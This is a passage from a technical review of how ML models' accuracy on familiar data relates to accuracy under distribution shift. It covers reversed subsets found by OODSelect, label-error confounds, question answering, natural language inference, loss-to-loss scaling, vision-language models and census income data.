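3. Give each example j a number sⱼ, which is 1 if the example is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. These numbers form the selection vector s. The accuracy of model i on the subset is then Σⱼ Zᵢⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ sⱼ.
4. Find the selection vector that minimizes

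correlation(ID accuracy, subset accuracy) + λ × (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

The correlation is the Pearson correlation across models, computed on probit axes. It ranges from −1 for a perfect falling line to 1 for a perfect rising line, and its square is R². S is the intended number of examples in the subset, and the second term penalizes subsets of any other size. There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so the method lets each sⱼ take any value between 0 and 1 and adjusts all of them gradually, much as training adjusts a network's parameters.

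Because the search chooses from tens of thousands of examples, it could pick a subset that reflects chance patterns in the matrix. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore use 60% of the models to choose the subset, 20% to choose the search settings, and the remaining 20% to measure the correlation they report.

### Results on seven test sets

The team trained 710 to 4,200 models per dataset. They count a correlation below −0.3 as a reversal and recommend using the largest subset that meets this threshold. The table lists that subset for each test set, with the correlations from their detailed results. A few models with extreme accuracies have less effect on the rank correlation than on the ordinary correlation.

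| OOD data | Examples in the subset | Share of the test set | Correlation, full set | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another institution | 55,000 of 71,433 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 25,000 of 52,823 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
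| VLCS (photographs from another collection) | 800 of 2,656 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife camera at a new location) | 1,500 of 6,122 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 250 of 3,929 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

In the paper's main plot, the correlation is −0.60 for the 55,000-image X-ray subset and 0.86 for the full set. The detailed results list the subset's correlation as −0.46 with a standard error of 0.14, so the strength of this reversal is uncertain. The reversal is much clearer in smaller X-ray subsets. With 30,000 images, or 42% of the full set, the ordinary and rank correlations are both −0.99.

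Salaudeen and colleagues report that their conclusions hold under rank correlation. This is true for the X-rays and most of the other rows. On PACS and hospital 5, however, the rank correlation is positive, so the falling line depends on a minority of models. If we required a rank correlation below −0.3 instead, the largest qualifying subset in their results would shrink from 60,000 patches to 15,000 at hospital 5, and from 250 sketches to 20 on PACS. The researchers warn that the PACS selection may be too small or noisy to be informative.

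The full-set correlations for Camelyon17 are surprisingly high, given how much scatter Miller and colleagues found on that dataset. The two studies used different models, and a wider spread of accuracies among the models would raise the correlation.

### What the controls rule out

Randomly chosen subsets generally kept the rising trend, so a smaller test set doesn't by itself reverse it. Choosing unusual-looking pictures doesn't by itself reverse it either, since the trend often stayed positive on the OOD images farthest from the training images according to CLIP's features.

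Another control used the examples that models most often got wrong. The correlation on these examples was mostly near zero, although the 2,500 most misclassified patches at hospital 5 had a rank correlation of −0.74. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude from this control that OODSelect does not simply find difficult or mislabeled examples. The control is convincing about difficulty but much less so about labels. For small subsets the correlation was often exactly zero, as it would be if every model got every example wrong. But in a task with two classes, a model that is right 70% of the time will match a wrong label 30% of the time, and a model that is right 90% of the time will match it only 10% of the time. Wrong labels therefore produce the falling trend that OODSelect is designed to find, which is why Kaplun and colleagues filtered their pictures with CLIP.

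When there are two classes, a trend can also reverse if the better models answer "abnormal" more often at the new hospital. They will then do worse on healthy patients, so in a subset made up mostly of healthy patients, accuracy will fall as performance on the familiar data improves. This can't be the main explanation for the X-rays, because images with no abnormal finding make up about the same share of the subset (39%) as of the full set (38%).

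The models used to test a subset may closely resemble those used to select it, since image models make many of the same mistakes. To check this, the team used each family of architectures for either selection or testing, but not both, for example choosing the subset with ResNets and testing it with vision transformers. On the X-rays, the reversal became weaker but did not disappear, so some of its strength comes from similarities between related models.

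Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, did not show the reversal. In zero-shot use, their accuracy on the selected subsets rose with their ID accuracy, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 0.94 on the X-rays and 1.00 on Camelyon17. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that this is not evidence of robustness. The models were not explicitly trained on either the ID or the OOD data, so both may be unfamiliar, or the models may have seen both, since the datasets are public. The result is still evidence against label errors as the main cause, because if most of the selected examples had wrong labels, better vision-language models should have done worse on them too.

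### New models but the same examples

The reversal also appears in the held-out models, so it isn't an artifact of the models used to find it. If the search had only fitted noise in the matrix, the correlation would have moved back toward zero on new models.

But Salaudeen and colleagues tested the new models on the same examples they had used in the search. OODSelect chooses examples based on which models got them right, so it can't be used to tell whether a new X-ray belongs in the subset. In a stricter test, researchers would divide the OOD images in two, run the search on one half, and turn the result into a rule that uses only the image or the patient's record. They would then apply the rule to the other half and check whether the trend still slopes downward there.

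Running OODSelect on ordinary ID test data would also help. Kaplun and colleagues found non-monotone pictures there too, so some subset of an ID test set would probably also have a falling trend. Without knowing how large that subset is, it is hard to say how much of the reversal under shift is due to the shift.

### How much accuracy is at stake

A correlation measures how closely the models follow a falling line, not how steep the line is. For example, without the 300 blurred pictures, the invented wildlife test set has 700 pictures, on which the three models score 90.0%, 88.6% and 87.1%. This subset is 70% of the test set, and accuracy on it has a correlation of almost exactly −1 with ID accuracy. Yet the model with the highest ID accuracy scores less than three points below the one with the lowest, and the whole difference comes from 100 pictures, since the models do equally well on the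 other 600.

A large reversed subset can therefore consist mostly of examples on which the models barely differ, and we can't tell from the correlation alone whether the 55,000 X-rays are like this. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in an MIT News article about the work (Jarvis, 2026, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*) that the model that is best on average could be the worst one for 6 to 75 percent of the new data. That could be true of average accuracy on the subset, as it is in the wildlife example, but readers could easily mistake it for a claim about each of those patients. A correlation of −0.46 is also weak enough that some models could do well on both the ID data and the subset.

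One version of the abstract by Salaudeen and colleagues says that the positive correlation is often an artifact of combining different kinds of OOD examples, while the version published by the NeurIPS conference says that it can be. The second wording fits the evidence better, since the reversed subset ranges from three quarters of the X-rays to a handful of sketches, and the sketch result is doubtful.

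### Whether the subsets mean anything

A subset is most useful when it is clear what its members have in common. In Terra Incognita, the excluded pictures tend to resemble the training data, for example by showing a bobcat in daylight at the center of the frame. The selected pictures include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots.

For the X-rays, the team compared patient records in the subset with those in the full set. The label "Pleural Other", which covers some conditions of the lining around the lungs, applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. Sex, race and the presence of support devices also differed significantly, but with tens of thousands of images, even small differences are statistically significant. The difference in support devices would fit a shortcut like the one in the chest-tube example, but it doesn't show that models relied on the devices.

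Salaudeen and colleagues also say that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest. A hospital could test this directly by plotting accuracy on all its patients with one of these conditions against ID accuracy. Finding more of these patients in a subset chosen for its falling trend is weaker evidence, because the subset also contains many patients without the condition.

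Most of the other datasets have no such records. The team offers two substitutes:

- **Overlap between subsets.** They ran a separate search for each subset size and divided the number of examples that two subsets share by the number in either. The overlap was greater than for random subsets. This shows that the search keeps finding the same examples, but it would do so for any stable cause, including wrong labels.
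- **Descriptions by language models.** They had AI models caption the images and suggest what set the selected ones apart. For the PACS sketches, the suggestions included "extreme weather conditions", and for VLCS they included X-ray images, although its five classes are birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. The researchers acknowledge that the descriptions were not consistent or robust.

They add that models may use features that people can't see or put into words, so people might be unable to describe a real subset. This is plausible, because other researchers have shown that models can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and no one knows how. But it also makes the claim harder to test, because a subset that no one can describe looks much like one with no common cause.

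### Flawed questions or revealing ones

Test designers have long used a similar statistic, the item-total correlation, to find faulty questions. It measures whether people who answer one question correctly also tend to do well on the whole test. If a single ability determines every answer, the correlation has to be positive, so a negative value suggests that something is wrong with the question. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applied this and two related measures to nine benchmarks for language models. When experts reviewed the flagged questions, up to 84% had evident flaws, such as a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording.

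Label errors are therefore a serious rival explanation for any subset found by searching for negative correlations. The 84% is a best case and comes from language benchmarks, so we can't assume it applies to X-rays. Truong and colleagues also show that a sound question can correlate negatively with others if the test measures several distinct skills. A picture with a misleading background might be such a question, since skill at using backgrounds helps on most pictures but hurts on that one.

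In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), reviewers examined flagged items by hand and found three recurring problems: labels that reward following a benchmark's construction rule over giving the better answer, errors inherited from older benchmarks, and items with no single best answer. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) counts an item as bad if its answer key is wrong or if it depends on something outside the intended skill, such as a spurious cue.

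Salaudeen and colleagues want to keep that last category. They recommend treating large reversed subsets as separate evaluation targets, whereas someone cleaning a benchmark might delete the same examples as defective. We can't tell from the statistics which approach is right. For the X-rays, radiologists could reread a random sample of selected and excluded images without knowing which were which. If they found similar rates of label errors in both groups, wrong labels would no longer be a good explanation for the reversal.

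### Features that help on average

Even if the labels are correct, someone could object that a feature isn't spurious if it improves accuracy across the whole OOD set. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute this view to Wenzel and colleagues, and reply that average performance is too narrow a measure. For example, much real-world data associates gender with occupation, so a benchmark collected in the ordinary way may contain this association in both the training and the test data. A model that relies on it will seem to generalize well but do worse on people who don't fit the pattern.

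Part of this disagreement is about which data count as shifted. If a spurious feature is one that stops predicting the label after the shift, the association between gender and occupation is spurious for the subset of people whose occupations don't fit it, but not for the whole test set. The reply is persuasive when those people form a group that someone can identify and has a duty to treat well. It is weaker when the subset is only a list of examples chosen by an algorithm, because nobody can tell in advance who is in it.

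The choice of model can still depend on which pictures matter most to the user. In the wildlife example, switching from the strongest model to the weakest gains 20 correct answers on the 700 pictures of the reversed subset and loses 90 on the blurred ones. The strongest model is therefore better for a user who cares equally about every picture, but someone who mainly cares about the 100 pictures with misleading backgrounds should switch or, better, look for a training method that improves accuracy on both kinds of picture.

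## Evidence from language models and tabular data

Almost all the linear trends described so far come from image classifiers. Text and tabular data shift in other ways. For example, people write product reviews differently from encyclopedia articles, and workers with the same job and education can earn much more in one place than in another.

### Question answering on new kinds of text

In SQuAD, a system answers a question by marking words in a passage. Its score, F1, gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with an accepted one. In a 2020 study, Miller and colleagues found almost no drop in scores on new questions about Wikipedia articles. They also had crowdworkers write questions about New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The workers had the same instructions for every source, so differences in scores should come from the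 passages.

| Source of the passages | Average drop for systems (points) | Drop for people (points) | Slope of the raw line | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The human scores in the table come from the researchers, who practiced on 500 SQuAD questions and then answered about 1,000 from each set. They lost only 3 points on the Amazon questions, so questions without a clear answer can't explain most of the systems' drop. The team also compared the sets by answer type, sentence structure and the reasoning required, but these differences explained little of the drop.

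As with CIFAR-10, the raw scale mostly explains the slope of 1.36 on Amazon reviews and the apparent catching up by better systems. XLNet-123 scored 94.9 on SQuAD and 85.7 on Amazon, while the older AllenNLP BiDAF scored 77.2 and 56.2. On probit axes, the line through these two systems has a slope of about 1.0. The probit scale also raised R² for Amazon from 0.89 to 0.94.

The SQuAD ranking is less dependable among the top systems. XLNet had the highest SQuAD score, 95.1, but scored 4 points lower than XLNet-123 on Amazon reviews. On New York Times articles, its score fell nearly 10 points from its SQuAD score, far more than the scores of systems that did similarly well on SQuAD.

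Miller and colleagues also tested systems from a 2019 competition whose entrants trained on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. The best, Delphi, was well above the line on Reddit and Amazon, but many others were close to it. More varied training data therefore sometimes helps with text, as it does with images.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to more than 350 models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. SQuAD was the ID dataset. The 15 OOD datasets included the four new SQuAD sets and others drawn from trivia questions, English exams and medical articles.

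Models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD's training data followed a single trend, with no noticeable difference between the three main designs of language model, or between adjusting all the parameters and adjusting only a few. Two training methods meant to improve robustness didn't help. Models of the three designs had been trained on different text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design, but any such effect must be small or happen to cancel out the effect of the text.

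Models that answered zero-shot and models that used in-context learning were both well above the trend. In in-context learning, the model reads a few solved examples along with the question, but its parameters stay fixed. The best in-context model had about the same average OOD score as the best fine-tuned model, although its SQuAD score was more than 10 points lower. Its high effective robustness therefore came with no gain in OOD performance. Increasing the number of fine-tuning examples for GPT models from 16 to 1,024 raised the SQuAD score and lowered effective robustness.

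CLIP showed the same pattern during fine-tuning. The zero-shot and in-context models never trained on SQuAD, so part of their height above the line may come from using SQuAD as the in-distribution test set, as with CLIP and its test set.

Results also differed among the 15 datasets that were averaged. On the new Wikipedia questions, nearly all models were close to the diagonal. On DROP, a dataset that tests reasoning over paragraphs, fine-tuned models' scores rose slowly with their SQuAD scores up to about 70, and quickly above that. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with web search results, the line was flatter than on the other datasets. Most zero-shot and in-context models had no advantage on SearchQA, but GPT-J and the largest OPT model did.

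### One hundred copies of BERT

The relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data is much less orderly in natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for this task. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the last layer.

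On MNLI's held-out examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on HANS, a dataset built to detect whether models rely on three shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This works for many ordinary pairs, but it fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor," which does not imply "The doctor paid the actor."

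On HANS examples where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On the simplest of these examples, which swap the subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%. Random guessing would give 50%, so most of each range is below chance.

The ID scores could hardly have predicted this. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the held-out MNLI examples. With disagreement on only 6.9% of the 9,815 examples, chance can move the difference between two copies' scores by up to about half a point either way, a large part of the total range of 1.2 points. When plotted, these models form a vertical line like those that D'Amour and colleagues attribute to underspecification. They don't show whether HANS accuracy would rise with MNLI accuracy over a wider range of MNLI scores.

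HANS is a severe test, and accuracy was reasonably consistent on five of its six main categories. If the categories are equally large, a 50-point range in one of them changes the overall score by only about 8 points. Copies of a model may differ even less under natural shifts. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned a larger relative of BERT on SQuAD six times, the copies had almost the same average effective robustness. Six copies may be too few to reveal a rare failure, but the contrast with HANS suggests that the choice of OOD data matters as much as the randomness of training.

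Later work indicates that the copies found two kinds of solution instead of varying around one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues that, among the same 100 models, copies relying on the shortcut and copies using sentence structure lie in separate "basins", regions of parameter values where the training loss is low. Averaging parameters, which worked for CLIP, may therefore work less well for copies from different basins.

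### Whether success on one shift predicts success on another

Accuracy on a second OOD dataset might identify the copies that do well on HANS, even if ID accuracy can't. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with eight language-inference datasets in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. They fine-tuned four OPT and three OLMo2 models, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each fine-tuning run used 32, 64 or 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI, a similar dataset based on image captions. They tested each model on all eight datasets at several points during training.

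Scores on two out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets usually rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task, so the team took steps to remove this effect.

1. For each OOD dataset, fit a curve that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy across the saved versions of a model.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual OOD accuracy. The remainder, or residual, is much like effective robustness, but measured against the model's own trend.
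3. Compute the correlation between the residuals on two OOD datasets. This is called a partial correlation.

Suppose the curves predict 70% on one dataset and 60% on another, and the model scores 74% and 57%, so its residuals are +4 and −3. If most saved versions have residuals with opposite signs like these, the partial correlation is negative, and versions that do better than expected on one dataset tend to do worse than expected on the other.

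Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern. The same two datasets could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Larger models did not have stronger partial correlations, and the choice of training dataset made no clear difference.

The finished models also show how much the choice of OOD dataset matters. The table gives average accuracy over three runs for the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples. SciTail comes from science exams, and PAWS contains sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning.

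| Model | SNLI, ID (%) | MNLI (%) | SciTail (%) | HANS (%) | PAWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 58.8 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2 32B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 69.6 |

The in-distribution accuracies of OPT and OLMo2 differ by only 2 points, but OPT is 16 points better on SciTail and OLMo2 is 20 points better on PAWS. Testing robustness on only one of these datasets could therefore make either model look better.

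The partial correlations are weaker evidence than this comparison. With 128 training examples, every OPT model's average accuracy was within four points of guessing on PAWS and two other datasets. Residuals on those datasets are probably mostly noise, so they wouldn't correlate reliably with anything. The results also concern changes within training runs on very little data, so they don't contradict the finding by Wenzel and colleagues that, across image models, accuracy on other shifted datasets was a better predictor than ID accuracy.

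### Losses in place of accuracies

In these studies, the fine-tuning dataset determines what counts as ID. A language model used straight after pretraining has no fine-tuning dataset, and its enormous pretraining dataset may include the test questions or others like them. Held-out text from the pretraining dataset is ID, but performance on it is usually measured by loss, not by accuracy on a task.

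The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each correct next piece of text, so a lower loss is better. Researchers can compute the same quantity for the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, which puts results on pretraining text and test questions on comparable scales.

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six collections of text and code. They made three kinds of plot:

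- **Train-to-train:** the training losses of two models of equal size that learned from equal amounts of different data.
- **Train-to-test:** one model's loss on its training distribution and its loss on other data.
- **Test-to-test:** the losses on one test of two models paired as in the first plot.

The train-to-test plot is the closest counterpart to accuracy on the line, because each point is a single model tested on two distributions. In all three, the points followed a curve called a shifted power law:

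L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the two losses. In the train-to-test case, E_x and E_y are the losses that would remain if the model and its training set were infinitely large. The researchers estimate E_x and E_y separately, then fit K and κ.

Moving E_y to the left side and taking logarithms gives

ln(L_y − E_y) ≈ ln K + κ × ln(L_x − E_x)

so the relation is a straight line after rescaling, with the logarithm of the excess loss in the role of the probit. On ordinary axes it is straight only when κ is 1. Suppose K is 1 and the excess loss on the training distribution falls from 1 to 0.5. The excess test loss falls to 0.71 if κ is 0.5, and to 0.25 if κ is 2. In the first case most of the improvement is still to come, and in the second most of it has already happened.

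When models trained on web text with little code were tested on code, κ was above 1, so each further improvement on English brought a smaller gain on code. For multiple-choice tests, κ was often below 1. Between pairs of training sets, κ ranged only from 0.88 to 1.13, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that even in this range a straight line would predict the losses of larger models substantially worse than their curves. The curves predicted losses well for models trained with 20 times as much computation as any used in the fit.

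E_y also shows a limit that more training cannot remove. The loss of a model trained on one collection can level off on a second collection well above what a model trained directly on the second would reach.

### What moves a language model to another curve

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 model checkpoints to test which training choices change the curve. When they had suitable models, they varied one feature of training at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve.

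| Change | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|
| Different pretraining data | Large |
| Removing duplicates from the same pretraining data | Slight |
| Different tokenizer (the rule for splitting text into pieces) | Minor |
| Different architecture, such as Mamba instead of Llama | Very slight |
| Model size, context length or optimizer settings | Little or none |

The architecture result is surprising because Llama and Mamba process text quite differently. The tokenizer result has one exception, a set of published models that fell noticeably off the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect the cause is a difference in how those models share parameters between their first and last layers, but didn't test this.

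They conclude that two models with the same pretraining data and similar training losses will perform about equally well on other tests. The 100 copies of BERT don't necessarily contradict this, because the main curves describe losses averaged over several common benchmarks, while HANS isolates constructions on which a shortcut fails. The copies had also been fine-tuned, and these experiments don't include fine-tuning.

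A predictable loss doesn't guarantee predictable accuracy either. If a model raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 20% and that of a wrong answer from 30% to 40%, its loss improves, but it still chooses the wrong answer. In the experiments, a Mamba model's loss on the ARC-Challenge science questions followed the curve closely, although the model never did better than guessing.

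The choice of horizontal axis matters here, as it did for CLIP. The main plots use loss on the FineWeb-Edu collection, even for models trained on other data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that other choices lead to the same conclusion. But they don't have matched ID and OOD versions of a single task, as ImageNet and ImageNetV2 provide. Their curves relate different kinds of text prediction, so they provide less evidence about how a model handles a shift within one task.

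### Vision-language models

Developers of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, often keep their training data private, so outsiders often can't tell which pictures are OOD. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the line between ID and OOD is also unclear because these models have no fixed list of categories. The paper calls an object OOD if the picture gives only weak evidence for it, for example because the object is in the background or has an unusual form.

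They found such objects by using two older image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each picture matches each category. They put objects that only one model flagged in a "simple" OOD set and objects that both flagged in a "hard" one. They then asked ten vision-language models whether each object was in the picture.

Lin and colleagues did not fit a trend. In a rough check using their published accuracies for the ten models, ID accuracy has a correlation of about 0.73 with accuracy on the simple set but only 0.23 with accuracy on the hard set. For example, InternVL2.5 scored higher than Qwen2.5-VL on ID data (91.7% versus 90.4%) but lower on the hard set (58.5% versus 68.7%).

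Ten models are too few to establish a trend, and eight of them had in-distribution accuracies within four points of each other. The hard set also resembles ImageNet-A in that the researchers selected it using the weaknesses of existing models. The low correlation may therefore reflect how similar each model is to CLIP and BLIP-2 rather than how well it performs on unfamiliar data.

### Incomes in California and Puerto Rico

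Tabular data has one row per case, such as a person, and one column per attribute. A common problem is that the relation between the attributes and the label changes, often because the table leaves out something important. For example, a census table may record a worker's age, education and occupation, but not local wages.

Suppose 60% of workers with a certain profile earn more than $50,000 in California, but 20% do in Puerto Rico. The best answer for this profile in California is "more than $50,000", which is right 60% of the time there and 20% in Puerto Rico. A model that ignored the profile and always answered "less" would be right 40% of the time in California and 80% in Puerto Rico. Learning the California pattern therefore raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy, even though the workers have the same recorded features in both places.

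Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, describe this kind of shift as far more common in real tables than the changes in appearance that most image benchmarks test. To study it, they trained models on California census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then tested them on data from four other states and Puerto Rico. They trained each model on the original table and again on text embeddings. To make the embeddings, they wrote each row as a sentence and used a language model to convert it to a list of 4,096 numbers.

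### Models that always give the same answer

Many of the models trained on embeddings collapsed, meaning they gave the same answer for everyone. In the test data, 62.0% of Californians and 89.4% of Puerto Ricans earned less than $50,000, so a model that always predicts less than $50,000 has exactly those accuracies. For one combination of embedding and training method, 125 of 203 models collapsed or nearly collapsed in both places, so they all lie at almost the same point on a plot.

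Among these 203 models, the ones that had not collapsed did not come close to forming a line. The group's R² was much higher than that of their counterparts trained on the original table, but this is therefore weak evidence that embeddings make OOD accuracy more predictable.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose 125 models lie at the collapsed point, and the other 78 have ID accuracies around 80% and OOD accuracies around 75%, with standard deviations of 1 and 5 points respectively and no relation between the two. R² is zero for the 78 models but about 0.83 for all 203, because the fitted line joins the two clusters. The line also slopes downward, which makes the 125 useless models appear more robust than the other 78.

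Accuracy is a poor measure for such unbalanced data. A neural network with settings that had done well in earlier work reached 90.1% accuracy in Puerto Rico, less than one percentage point above what it would get by always giving the same answer. Its macro F1, which weights the two income groups equally, was only 56.7%. Macro F1 makes it easier to recognize models that have collapsed to a single answer, since they score about 38% in California and 47% in Puerto Rico. But those models still fall on the same point in the plot, so R² can remain misleadingly high.

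For neural networks tested on data from Arizona, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data followed a line when the models used the original table, but not when they used embeddings of the same people.

Mattioli and colleagues tried a wide grid of training settings, and the share of collapsed models depends on that grid. A developer who chose models by ID accuracy would discard nearly all the collapsed ones, since their 62% accuracy is far below the roughly 82% that good models reached in California. Collapsed models are more likely to mislead researchers who plot every model they trained. Those researchers can count how often each model gives each answer, remove the models that always give the same one, and fit the line again.
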